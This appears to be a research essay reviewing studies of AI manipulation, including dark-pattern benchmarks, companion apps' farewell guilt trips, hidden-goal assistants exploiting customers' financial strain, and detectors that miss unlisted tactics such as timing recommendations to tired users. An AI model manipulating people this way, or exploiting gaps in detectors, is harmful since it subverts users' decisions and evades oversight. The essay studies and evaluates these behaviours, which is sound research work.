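*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) starts from philosophers' disagreement about manipulation. It focuses mainly on systems that manipulate people although nobody designed them to. For example, a recommender system trained to keep people watching might lead them into a long video series, because people who have spent hours on a series are reluctant to give it up. The paper describes four dimensions that a definition of manipulation could use, but does not choose a definition.

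- Incentives: influencing people increases the system's reward during training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. (This implies nothing about whether it has a mind.)
- Covertness: people are to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: on one proposal, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it.

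Each dimension is hard to use. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. Training may fail to make the system act on the incentive, and an untrained system with random settings could, by an extraordinary coincidence, produce highly manipulative messages. Asking people whether they noticed an influence may lead them to say yes. People's beliefs change constantly, so measuring harm requires an estimate of how they would have changed without the system.

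The four dimensions resemble the criteria of a cluster account, but Carroll and colleagues do not say how many a case must meet. Even if a definition simply required a particular combination of one or more dimensions, there would be 15 possible definitions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) used incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative techniques". It treated covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation, not its defining feature, because relying on covertness can backfire. For instance, a test for hidden influence would miss open nagging.

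*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to persuade people by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, in a way that is likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. The definition has the form "(A or B), and C", but it is a unified account because C, the likely damage to decision-making, is common to every case. This makes it closely related to the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. The definition doesn't mention intent or covertness.

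Alongside the definition, they list 37 features of AI systems, grouped under six mechanisms and ranked by how likely each mechanism is to harm people's ability to decide for themselves.

| Mechanism | Some of the features | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, threats, social conformity pressure | Higher |
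| Anthropomorphism | First-person pronouns, simulated emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, claims of shared interests | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | Anchoring, decoys, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalization | Adapting to a user's views or personality | Lower |

The list covers persuasion in general, so the definition is still needed to determine when a feature is manipulative. Personalization, for example, can improve honest advice, as when a chatbot recommends a break to someone with a history of burnout. The list also has the same problem as Article 5 of the AI Act, because one of its items is "manipulative strategies". Some of the features are tactics used by an influencer, such as gaslighting, rather than psychological processes in the person influenced, such as anchoring (relying too much on the first figure one hears).

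El-Sayed and colleagues compiled the list from published research and workshops with academics, and kept only mechanisms that the literature clearly links to persuasion. They do not claim that it is complete. It is a good record of what researchers had studied by 2024, but a new tactic could meet the definition without appearing on it.

### Looking for tactics in what chatbots write

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made one, *DarkBench*, for dark patterns in chatbots. They described six categories, wrote prompts intended to provoke each kind of behaviour, and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three language models then judged the 9,240 replies.

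| Category | What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarizing or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
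| Brand bias | Making the developer's own products seem better | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views by even slight dishonesty | 13% |

The average across categories was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 61% (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B). These figures do not measure how often people encounter dark patterns in ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke them. Developers have since released several generations of models.

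Harmful generation is an odd item on this list. If a user asks for a false news story and gets one, the story may mislead its readers, but nobody has manipulated the user. Kran and colleagues include the category because such output is undesirable and matters for chatbots especially. This makes sense if the aim is to find bad behaviour, but it affects any comparison of how manipulative the models are. GPT-4's overall rate is 49% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's is 48%, but without harmful generation the averages would be about 45% for GPT-4 and 50% for Gemini.

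The list has no category for pressure. Kran and colleagues chose their categories by considering the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, tried nine, and kept six. They acknowledge that other products might nag users through notifications, or use "confirmshaming", which makes people feel bad about refusing an offer. Their test could hardly have detected nagging, which requires repetition, because each model gave only one reply to each prompt.

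Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 manipulation strategies across 1,000 scenarios in two languages, and its tests of 13 models produced 13,000 dialogues. Such benchmarks can track how tactics combine and change during a conversation. That matters for cases like Cohen's colleague, where no single compliment would attract attention but the compliments gradually become more frequent and better timed.

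Lists can also use the same word for different things. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes software that warns users about dark patterns during a conversation, and its categories include sycophancy, anthropomorphization and sneaking. "Sneaking" here means introducing a topic the user never raised as though it followed naturally. A faithful summary that ended with an unrequested hotel recommendation would be sneaking in this sense but not in the earlier one. Two benchmarks could therefore report very different rates of "sneaking" for the same model without contradicting each other. The meaning of "sycophancy" has also changed, from dishonesty that reinforces a user's opinions to hollow flattery.

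### What happens when someone says goodbye

Whether a chatbot's text contains a manipulative tactic is a separate question from whether the tactic works. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied both questions only at the moment when the user of a companion app says goodbye. They chose this moment because the companies earn money from the time people spend in their apps, and a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave.

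The first test covered six apps, with 200 conversations in each. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. So companion apps need not respond in this way, but with only one exception, it is unclear whether the company's aims or something else about the app explains the difference.

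De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment. 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. They received either a plain farewell or a message that used one of these five tactics, and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Message in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average further messages | Average seconds stayed |
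|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A wish for a calm and peaceful day | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | A hint of one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | A description of grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | A complaint about not getting an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | A protest that the two were just getting to know each other | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
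| Emotional neglect | A plea from a companion that exists solely for the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply can use more than one tactic.)

All five tactics made people stay longer, but apparently for different reasons. Participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and pleased they had felt when the message arrived. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint that there was one more thing to say. Anger helped explain why people who received any of the five messages wrote more, though not why they stayed longer. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. Neither did guilt, even though the companion's plea that it exists solely for the user looks like a clear attempt to make the user feel guilty.

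This is some of the clearest evidence that a tactic can work through a different mechanism than the one it appears to use. Someone classifying the messages by their wording would probably put the plea under guilt, but it seems to have worked partly by annoying people. The evidence is limited because participants rated their feelings only after the whole conversation and had known Jessie for just 15 minutes. A person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may well feel guilty about leaving.

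The results don't settle whether manipulation is many things. Curiosity and anger are different mechanisms, but both led people to stay longer. Staying longer also isn't the same as being manipulated. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that De Freitas and colleagues read, the participant explicitly repeated that he or she wanted to leave. Even a message telling the chatbot that it is creepy counts as engagement in the table. On the Mistake Account, even the hint of one more thing to say would be manipulative only if people were wrong to stay for it, which depends partly on whether the chatbot had anything worth hearing.

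### Eight cues and 10,101 participants

The largest of these studies, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It expands on results that Google had already published in the Gemini 3 Pro model card and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Other developers have begun to mention harmful manipulation or related ideas in such documents, but Akbulut and colleagues say the standards for evaluating it are still at an early stage.

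Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third of them then read information cards. The others talked to the model, which had a secret instruction to promote one side. In half of these conversations the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, and in the other half it was told not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. Afterwards everyone gave an opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

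To measure the tactics, Akbulut and colleagues selected eight "cues" after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Another language model then searched the policy conversations for these cues. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use the tactics and in 8.8% when it was not. The most frequent cues were fear, guilt and "othering", which sets the user's group against a supposedly worse one.

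The table shows how many people moved at least half the remaining distance towards the extreme on the side the cards or the model promoted. It covers only people who were neutral or already leaned that way.

| Subject | Information cards | Secret goal only | Secret goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In the policy conversations, instructing the model to use tactics made the cues more than three times as frequent but barely affected people's opinions. The model was persuasive there, but the listed tactics seem to have added little. They may have mattered more in finance and health, where the differences between the last two columns are statistically significant, but nobody counted the cues in those conversations.

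Individual cues also had unexpected associations with the outcomes. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations with othering or attempts to make them doubt other sources. The model may have used guilt trips mainly on people who were already resisting, so this does not show that guilt trips backfire. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many associations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

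The cards were also one-sided. Someone who read about high-speed rail saw either six arguments for it or six against it. Cherry-picking is one of the 37 features on the 2024 list, so by that standard even the control group received a potentially manipulative message. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided text, and it cannot show how either compares with balanced advice.

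A different definition of manipulation would change the result even more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from the user. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the model had a secret objective in every conversation. Participants who talked about policy with the model that had only a secret objective tended to agree that it gave them a balanced perspective (an average rating of 3.70 out of 5). On this definition, nearly all of those conversations could count as manipulation, although only 8.8% of the replies contained a cue.

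### What the judges were looking for

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation much as El-Sayed and colleagues did, as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. But the language model searched the conversations for the eight cues and did not apply this definition. Only some of the cues are defined as involving a fault.

| Cue | Must the influence be false, unfair or exaggerated? |
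|---|---|
| False promises | Yes, the reward must be highly unlikely |
| Appeal to fear | Yes, the danger must be exaggerated or invented |
| Othering and maligning | Yes for scapegoating, otherwise unclear |
| False urgency or scarcity | The name implies it, but the definition doesn't require it |
| Appeal to guilt | No |
| Social conformity pressure | No |
| Doubt in the user's environment | No |
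| Doubt in the user's perception | No |

Suppose a driver who has injured a cyclist and fled asks a chatbot for advice, and it reminds him of the cyclist's injuries. The reminder is an appeal to guilt by the cue's definition because it makes him feel that he has acted wrongly. But it need not weaken his capacity to reason, so it may not be manipulation by the general definition. Similarly, a chatbot that warns a user about a fraudulent investment website raises doubts about a source of information but leaves the user better informed. The cue for fear avoids this problem because it excludes accurate warnings.

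Akbulut and colleagues found that the judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples that experts had labelled. They also asked people to use the written definitions to label harder examples, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged as containing a cue. The new judge agreed with these labels only 57.3% of the time. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed with the judge slightly more often than expected by chance, and with laypeople no more often than chance.

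The harder set contained no obvious negatives, so the judge was not necessarily wrong about 43% of all replies. But the total of 30.3% must include some replies that other people would classify differently. We would expect this disagreement if people are unsure which combinations of features make an appeal manipulative, though loose definitions or careless labelling could also produce it.

In the study of companion apps, however, the two coders agreed almost perfectly. This was partly because they had developed the categories themselves, and partly because they knew each reply was a response to a goodbye, which made it easy to recognize one that told the user not to leave. Recognizing an exaggerated warning in a conversation about tax policy is harder because it requires some knowledge of tax policy.

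### Comparing the lists

The next table compares the 2024 mechanisms with the three lists that researchers have tested most fully: chatbot dark patterns, farewell tactics and Google DeepMind's eight cues.

| | Mechanisms (2024) | Dark patterns (2025) | Farewell tactics (2025) | Eight cues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Threats, conformity pressure | None | Demands for an answer, restraint | Conformity pressure, urgency |
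| Misleading framing | Reference points, cherry-picking | Altered meaning in summaries | None | None |
| Emotional appeals | Fear, guilt | False friendship | Neglect, leaving too soon | Fear, guilt |
| Use of biases | Anchoring, defaults, decoys | None | Curiosity about withheld information | Scarcity, conformity |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Both | Sycophancy | None | None |
| On this list only | Personalization | Brand bias, harmful generation | Ignoring a goodbye | False urgency |
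| Sorted by | Mechanism, with some tactics | Tactic, with one kind of harm | Tactic, in one situation | Tactic |
| General definition | Yes | Only in terms of "manipulate" | Yes, for goodbyes | Yes |

No specific tactic appears on all four lists. Emotional appeals are the only broad kind of tactic that all of them cover, and even these range from false friendship to fear. The dark patterns and the eight cues share no items, but the farewell tactics overlap with both because they include appeals to friendship and to guilt. This pattern of overlap is a little like the one Wittgenstein described among games.

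Most of the eight cues come from one of the six mechanisms of 2024, "manipulative strategies". The experts Google DeepMind consulted judged these cues the most important dangers to people's ability to decide for themselves. The selection leaves out flattery, anchoring, selective omission and threats, the plainest form of pressure on the longer list. A model that mainly flattered its users, or always mentioned the survival rate and never the fatality rate, could do very well on this test.

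Researchers who start from the business model of a subscription service will look for different tactics from researchers who worry about elections, so the differences between their lists should not be treated as evidence for pluralism. A unified theorist can regard every list as a partial inventory of the ways to damage someone's reasoning.

Most researchers who list manipulative tactics assume that the tactics share a feature, but they disagree about what it is. Google DeepMind's researchers identify it as damage to reasoning. Kran and colleagues describe dark patterns as practices that implicitly manipulate people's behaviour against their intention, which is circular as an account of manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues require an emotional appeal, made after the user says goodbye, that exploits an emotional vulnerability to try to override the user's wish to leave. One tactic on their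 list, ignoring the goodbye, fits this badly because such a reply need not appeal to any emotion.

Akbulut and colleagues cite Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, Klenk, and Noggle in support of their definition, although these philosophers disagree even about ordinary cases such as open nagging. The disagreement hardly matters for the experiment, since the judge never has to choose between the theories. In practice, the evaluation resembles the pragmatic approach that some writers recommend for ethics and law.

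Policy documents sort tactics in a third way, by the harm they cause. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI follows Article 5 in defining harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. A developer can count cues before releasing a model, but serious harm usually appears only after release, and no ethics committee would let researchers cause it in an experiment. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore used small stakes instead, such as a bonus of a few dollars. They also hold that the process of manipulation harms people even when it fails to change their minds, so they would be concerned by a guilt trip that the user laughs off, even though a regulator who looks only at outcomes might not be.

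Suppose a companion app tells its users when they sign up that the company earns money from every minute they stay. When a user says goodbye, the app replies that it will be lonely without her. She finds this silly but stays for another five minutes because she has nothing better to do. The reply is a farewell tactic and an appeal to guilt, and it would probably also count as anthropomorphization. But the company's objective is not hidden, her reasoning seems sound, and she has suffered no significant harm. An evaluator using a list of tactics would record manipulation, while one using the definition based on hidden objectives, or the one based on damaged reasoning, might not.

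## What a list can and cannot do for AI safety

An evaluator who finds a guilt appeal in a companion app's farewell message has described only one reply. A developer usually wants to know more, such as which of two models manipulates people less, or whether a fix for guilt appeals will also reduce flattery. Whether a list of tactics can answer these questions depends partly on what the tactics have in common.

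### One score or several

Suppose an evaluator looks for three tactics in the conversations of two models.

| | Guilt appeals | False urgency | Flattery | Average, equal weights | Average, false urgency counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 1% | 3% | 4.0 | 3.25 |
| Model B | 2% | 5% | 4% | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Model A is worse if all three tactics count equally, and model B is worse if false urgency counts twice. The ranking changes once false urgency has more than 1.25 times the weight of each of the other tactics, because 8 + 3 + w equals 2 + 4 + 5w when w, the weight of false urgency, is 1.25. A fairly small disagreement about how bad false urgency is can therefore reverse the ranking.

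Pluralism gives an evaluator no correct way to weight different tactics when combining them into a score for how manipulative a model is. If guilt appeals and false urgency are manipulative for unrelated reasons, they share no quantity on which to compare them. A unified theory could in principle supply one. On the Mistake Account, for example, an evaluator could weight each tactic by how often it leads people into a mistake. A pluralist could weight tactics by the harm they do, but the total would then measure harm rather than manipulativeness.

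The weights can also depend on the reason for weighting. In the experiment with *AI Watchdog*, participants complied with sycophancy 77% of the time and with anthropomorphization 73% of the time, so weights based on influence over choices would be about equal for the two. But participants flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time and anthropomorphization 14%, so someone who worries most about unnoticed influence would give sycophancy more weight. The researchers made these exploratory comparisons after the fact.

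An average can also hide opposite results. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, often with a goal hidden from the customer. In one case, a customer who was short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant always recommended the refund. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave her lack of money as the reason.

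Jiang and colleagues compared each message that disclosed a vulnerability with one that stated the opposite. In the nine open-source models, an openly stated goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when the message disclosed financial strain than when it stated the opposite. The difference was 6.7 points for distress and −3.4 for lack of knowledge, and there was no effect for having nobody to ask. The average of about 3 points obscures how much the results varied between vulnerabilities.

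A model's rank may depend on the task as well. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six models by how manipulative they were in each of five settings, including a debate, a sale and a negotiation. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sale.

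This doesn't quite show that models have no general tendency to manipulate. With only six models, chance often produces correlations of 0.4 or more, positive or negative. The measures also differ a great deal. The debate score depends on how far jurors' beliefs moved. In another setting, a model scored higher by contributing less to a common pool, which looks more like free-riding than manipulation. But Zaman and colleagues used one general definition throughout, so adopting a definition is not enough to produce a stable ranking of the models.

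Evaluators can avoid choosing weights by reporting each tactic separately. If one model has a lower rate for every tactic, it is better under any weighting. Otherwise the developer has to say which tactic matters more for the product. False urgency might matter most for a hotel-booking service, and guilt for a companion app. Evaluators should also report what share of conversations contain at least one tactic, which an average cannot show. Depending on how often the tactics occur together, that share could be from 8% to 12% for model A and from 5% to 11% for model B.

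### When small errors add up

Reporting each kind of manipulation separately suggests using a separate detector for each, and the detectors' false alarms accumulate. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 2% of innocent conversations, independently of one another, an innocent conversation has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, probability of passing all ten. About 18% of innocent conversations would therefore set off at least one alarm. With 40 detectors, the figure would be about 55%.

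*In-context learning for the classification of manipulation techniques in phishing emails* (2025) reports a separate experiment for each of 40 techniques, with very uneven results. For some, such as "door in the face" (a large request that makes the next one seem modest), the models never identified the technique correctly. Some of the 40 may simply be rare in phishing emails.

False alarms matter more when manipulation is uncommon. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations contain manipulation and the ten detectors catch 900 of them. They will also flag about 18,100 of the other 99,000, so fewer than one in 20 flagged conversations will contain manipulation.

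Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent. If all ten made their mistakes on the same conversations, together they would flag only 2% of innocent ones. If their mistakes never overlapped, they would flag 20%. A developer could also keep the combined rate at 2% by making each detector stricter about what it flags. With independent errors, each could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of innocent conversations, and would probably miss more real manipulation.

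A single detector for a common feature would avoid the accumulation of false alarms, but it would have to be accurate. Jiang and colleagues tested detectors for one fairly general pattern, in which an assistant uses something the customer has disclosed to push an option. Language models given only a question about the pattern were right at most 62% of the time on average, and detectors trained on examples were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the trained detectors' errors were evenly divided between misses and false alarms, they would wrongly flag about 21% of harmless replies, slightly more than the ten imaginary detectors together. The test may have been easier than real use, since it included only replies on which two labelling models had agreed.

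The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that names a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Participants who saw these warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden objective than those who didn't. But all 488 participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how a false warning affects trust in an honest one. People who see warnings in nearly one in five honest conversations may begin to ignore them, or stop trusting good advice.

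### Does training against one tactic reduce the others?

If manipulative tactics have nothing in common, training a model to avoid guilt trips may not make it flatter people less. If they share a feature that the model has learned to represent, we would expect the training to reduce other tactics somewhat too.

The closest experiments concern sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with a user's false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and took the average difference between examples with and without each behaviour. Adding this difference to the activations as the model writes, which is called steering, makes the behaviour more common, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less common.

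In the model Qwen3-30B, steering false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points, and the largest side effect was 7.9 points. A developer could therefore reduce one kind of sycophancy and leave the other almost unchanged.

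Other methods may not separate them. Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" as a whole with some success. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction calculated from mixed examples can still affect several behaviours at once. Training on mixed examples might do the same.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides sycophantic agreement further. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim but gives way when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it abandons a neutral position and endorses the user's view. Baez and colleagues trained simple detectors on the activations for one kind and tested them on both. In the first four rows of the table, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the last row, 1 means the steering directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

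| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on factual, tested on factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on factual, tested on opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained on opinion, tested on opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinion, tested on factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Factual and opinion sycophancy are closely related inside Gemma but not inside Llama. In Llama, steering with a single combined direction reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% at best, while using two separate directions reduced them to 9% and 7%. If transfer between two such similar behaviours depends on the model, transfer between guilt trips and false urgency may too.

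*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on bad advice in one area began to misbehave in others, while models fine-tuned on good advice did not. When a model was trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the wider misbehaviour. These results suggest that a model can represent many kinds of bad conduct together, but the models were trained on bad advice and code, not on manipulative tactics.

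The results of *CogManip* are consistent with limited transfer. Models relied heavily on sycophancy and deception, but tended to obscure facts or undermine the user's perspective rather than deny facts outright. We would expect this pattern if developers had trained away the crudest tactics without affecting the subtler ones. But the benchmark did not compare models before and after such training, so the pattern could have other causes.

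Researchers could directly test whether training a model against one tactic also reduces its use of others. Suppose a model uses guilt appeals in 8% of conversations, false urgency in 5% and flattery in 4%, and training reduces guilt appeals to 1%. There has been some transfer if the other two rates both fall to 2%, but none if they stay the same. They might also rise, say to 8% and 6%, because a model still rewarded for keeping customers may replace one effective tactic with others. The researchers would need a second copy of the model, trained for as long on unrelated material, to check that the changes did not come from further training in general.

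Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about pluralism, which concerns how manipulation affects people. A chatbot's guilt trips and flattery might both come from one learned tendency to keep users talking, in which case weakening that tendency would reduce both. The two tactics might still work on users through different mechanisms.

### Tactics that nobody has listed

Suppose a shopping assistant's training rewards it for sales, and customers agree more readily when tired. The assistant learns to answer questions fully and truthfully but to hold back its recommendation until late in a long evening conversation. It does not flatter, threaten, lie to or hurry anyone. None of the eight cues Google DeepMind tested for covers this, so a detector for those cues should find nothing.

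Researchers can add tactics to a list as they learn of them. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) drew its categories of chatbot dark patterns from reported incidents as well as earlier research. But some tactics are unlikely to be reported. For example, a customer who buys a vacuum cleaner at midnight is unlikely to report how late the recommendation came.

Evaluators could instead word the list so that it covers tactics nobody has named. The table compares three ways of doing this.

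| Remedy | Possible wording | Applied to the late recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended list | "Guilt appeals, false urgency, flattery and similar tactics" | Depends on whether it is similar enough to something on the list |
| General clause | "Or any other influence likely to impair a person's decision" | Manipulative if tired customers choose worse |
| Cluster judgment | "Consider the following criteria together" | Probably manipulative, because it is hidden, unexpected and exploits a weakness |

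The open-ended list is the easiest to write but gives the least guidance. Waiting until a customer is tired resembles false urgency, because both exploit moments when people think less carefully. But it also resembles the patience of a good shop assistant who lets customers ask all their questions first. McGinn's objection to family resemblance would suggest that calling a tactic "similar" to those on the list helps little until someone says which similarities count.

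With a general clause, researchers know what to look for and can test whether tired customers do choose worse. But a pluralist who adds such a clause has accepted a unified definition for everything that isn't on the list. The clause also works only as well as the people or programs that apply it, and a detector may have learned only particular cases even if the clause is general. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained, for example, worked on replies from unfamiliar models but became less reliable with vulnerabilities missing from their training examples.

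Evaluators can make a cluster judgment without naming the tactic or showing that customers choose badly. But they may disagree about the result, as people might about the tenant and her landlord, so cluster judgment is probably more useful for choosing cases to discuss than as a test that a model must pass before release.

Whichever wording they use, evaluators should read some conversations that no detector has flagged. If they choose 300 at random and find no manipulation, they can be about 95% confident that the rate among unflagged conversations is below 1%, because at a rate of 1%, a sample of that size would contain no manipulation only about 5% of the time. A service with a million conversations a day could still have thousands that are manipulative.

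Reading may not be enough to catch the late recommendation, because it looks innocent in any one conversation. Someone would have to compare many conversations to notice that the assistant waited longer with customers who seemed likely to tire.

### Systems without intentions

The shopping assistant is also a problem for theories that require an intention. Noggle, for example, holds that manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* objects that when AI produces or selects an influence, intentions are often missing or hard to identify.

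There are good reasons to require intent. *DECEPTICON* (2025), which studies how dark patterns mislead AI agents that use websites, makes intent central to its definition to exclude designs that are merely poor. A customer who clicks the wrong button because a careless designer put it in an odd place has not necessarily been manipulated.

Sometimes the intention belongs to a person behind the system, as when an airline writes a sales goal into its assistant's instructions. But an auditor who sees only the conversation may not be able to tell whether this is so. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the open-source models pushed the option in question in 13.9% of replies even when nobody had given them a goal. When the instructions told an assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals scored 53 at recognizing whether a push came from the operator. Guessing scores 50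 and perfect performance scores 100. Training on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84. A theory that makes manipulation depend on the operator's intention can therefore classify two replies differently even when they look the same to the customer.

In other cases, nobody intends the influence. The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors describe one in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to find videos and advertisements that will interest people. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks, and it ends up showing American users gun advertisements and extremist videos that urge insurrection. Some users like the videos, and others watch in fear. The engineer expected none of this, but it is tempting to say that the algorithm manipulates at least the frightened users.

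In their 2022 chapter *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp and her co-authors consider three options. Philosophers could adjust existing theories to cover machines, set aside the question of whether machines really manipulate, or change the concept of manipulation.

Dropping intention and defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses rational decision-making would include too much. Daniel has been sober for three months and has left the partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has not manipulated him, even though the stranger's appearance bypassed his judgment.

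Pepp and her co-authors therefore add that the influence must exist partly because it tends to bypass people's judgment. The algorithm shows extremist videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to, whereas the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the stranger has that face. Klenk explains his own view in Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, which similarly allows an influence to be non-accidental because of its function, even if nobody intends it.

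The added condition seems to cover the shopping assistant, whose delays exist because they increase sales. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that sends a guilt trip only because its training text contained many of them. One could say that people wrote those guilt trips because they work, so their effect still helps explain the chatbot's behavior. But the same reasoning would seem to cover a newborn's round face, which may exist partly because it makes adults feel protective before they think about it, and few people would say that the face manipulates the parents.

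Setting aside the question of whether software can manipulate is easier for evaluators than for courts that have to apply the EU's AI Act. Zaman and colleagues do something similar when they treat manipulation as a property of a model's behavior and make no claims about its intentions. A safety team can likewise judge the late recommendations harmful and stop them without answering that question.

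Changing the concept would mean deciding what we need the word "manipulation" for. If we want it to make companies take precautions before they release a system, a concept that doesn't require intention may be the most useful. But customers who hear that a machine manipulated them may assume that someone planned it, and a company might be blamed for malice when it was only careless.

A cluster account seems to need no such change, because it doesn't require intention. Two of Cohen's ten criteria concern intention, and two others, acting for one's own sake and making someone a pawn in a plan, are hard to apply to a system without aims. The Instagram algorithm arguably meets the remaining six. It adapts to what holds each user's attention, exploits fear, gets past users' judgment, doesn't reveal why it chose a video, changes what users watch, and does all this in an app where they don't expect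 it.

But the stranger at dinner arguably meets five of these six. The stranger's face affects Daniel for the worse, acts on a weakness, gets past his judgment and takes him by surprise, and he may not realize at first why he wants a drink. A cluster theorist has to explain why the algorithm manipulates people and the stranger does not. The most natural explanation is that the algorithm adjusts to people's reactions, while the stranger's face does not depend on Daniel's reactions. That is close to the condition that Pepp and her co-authors add to a unified theory.

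A unified theory, like a cluster account, can allow for manipulation without intention. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) starts from the person who is manipulated and argues that behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. The theory depends heavily on the words "in the relevant sense", because an injustice also explains why a robbery victim hands over a wallet. On this theory, Othello's behaviour would be manipulated even if Iago were a cyborg, since Othello would still have suffered the same wrong.

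### What a definition adds

Developers can learn from a list what to avoid, but not always why. Klenk (2025) argues that debates about generative AI need a conception of manipulation that can guide design, and a unified definition could guide it even for tactics that nobody has seen before. Suppose a company tells its developers not to make customers misjudge their reasons for buying. Someone might then check whether the late recommendations lead to worse choices. If customers returned 25% of what they bought after a late recommendation but only 12% after an early one, that would be some evidence that late recommendations lead to worse choices.

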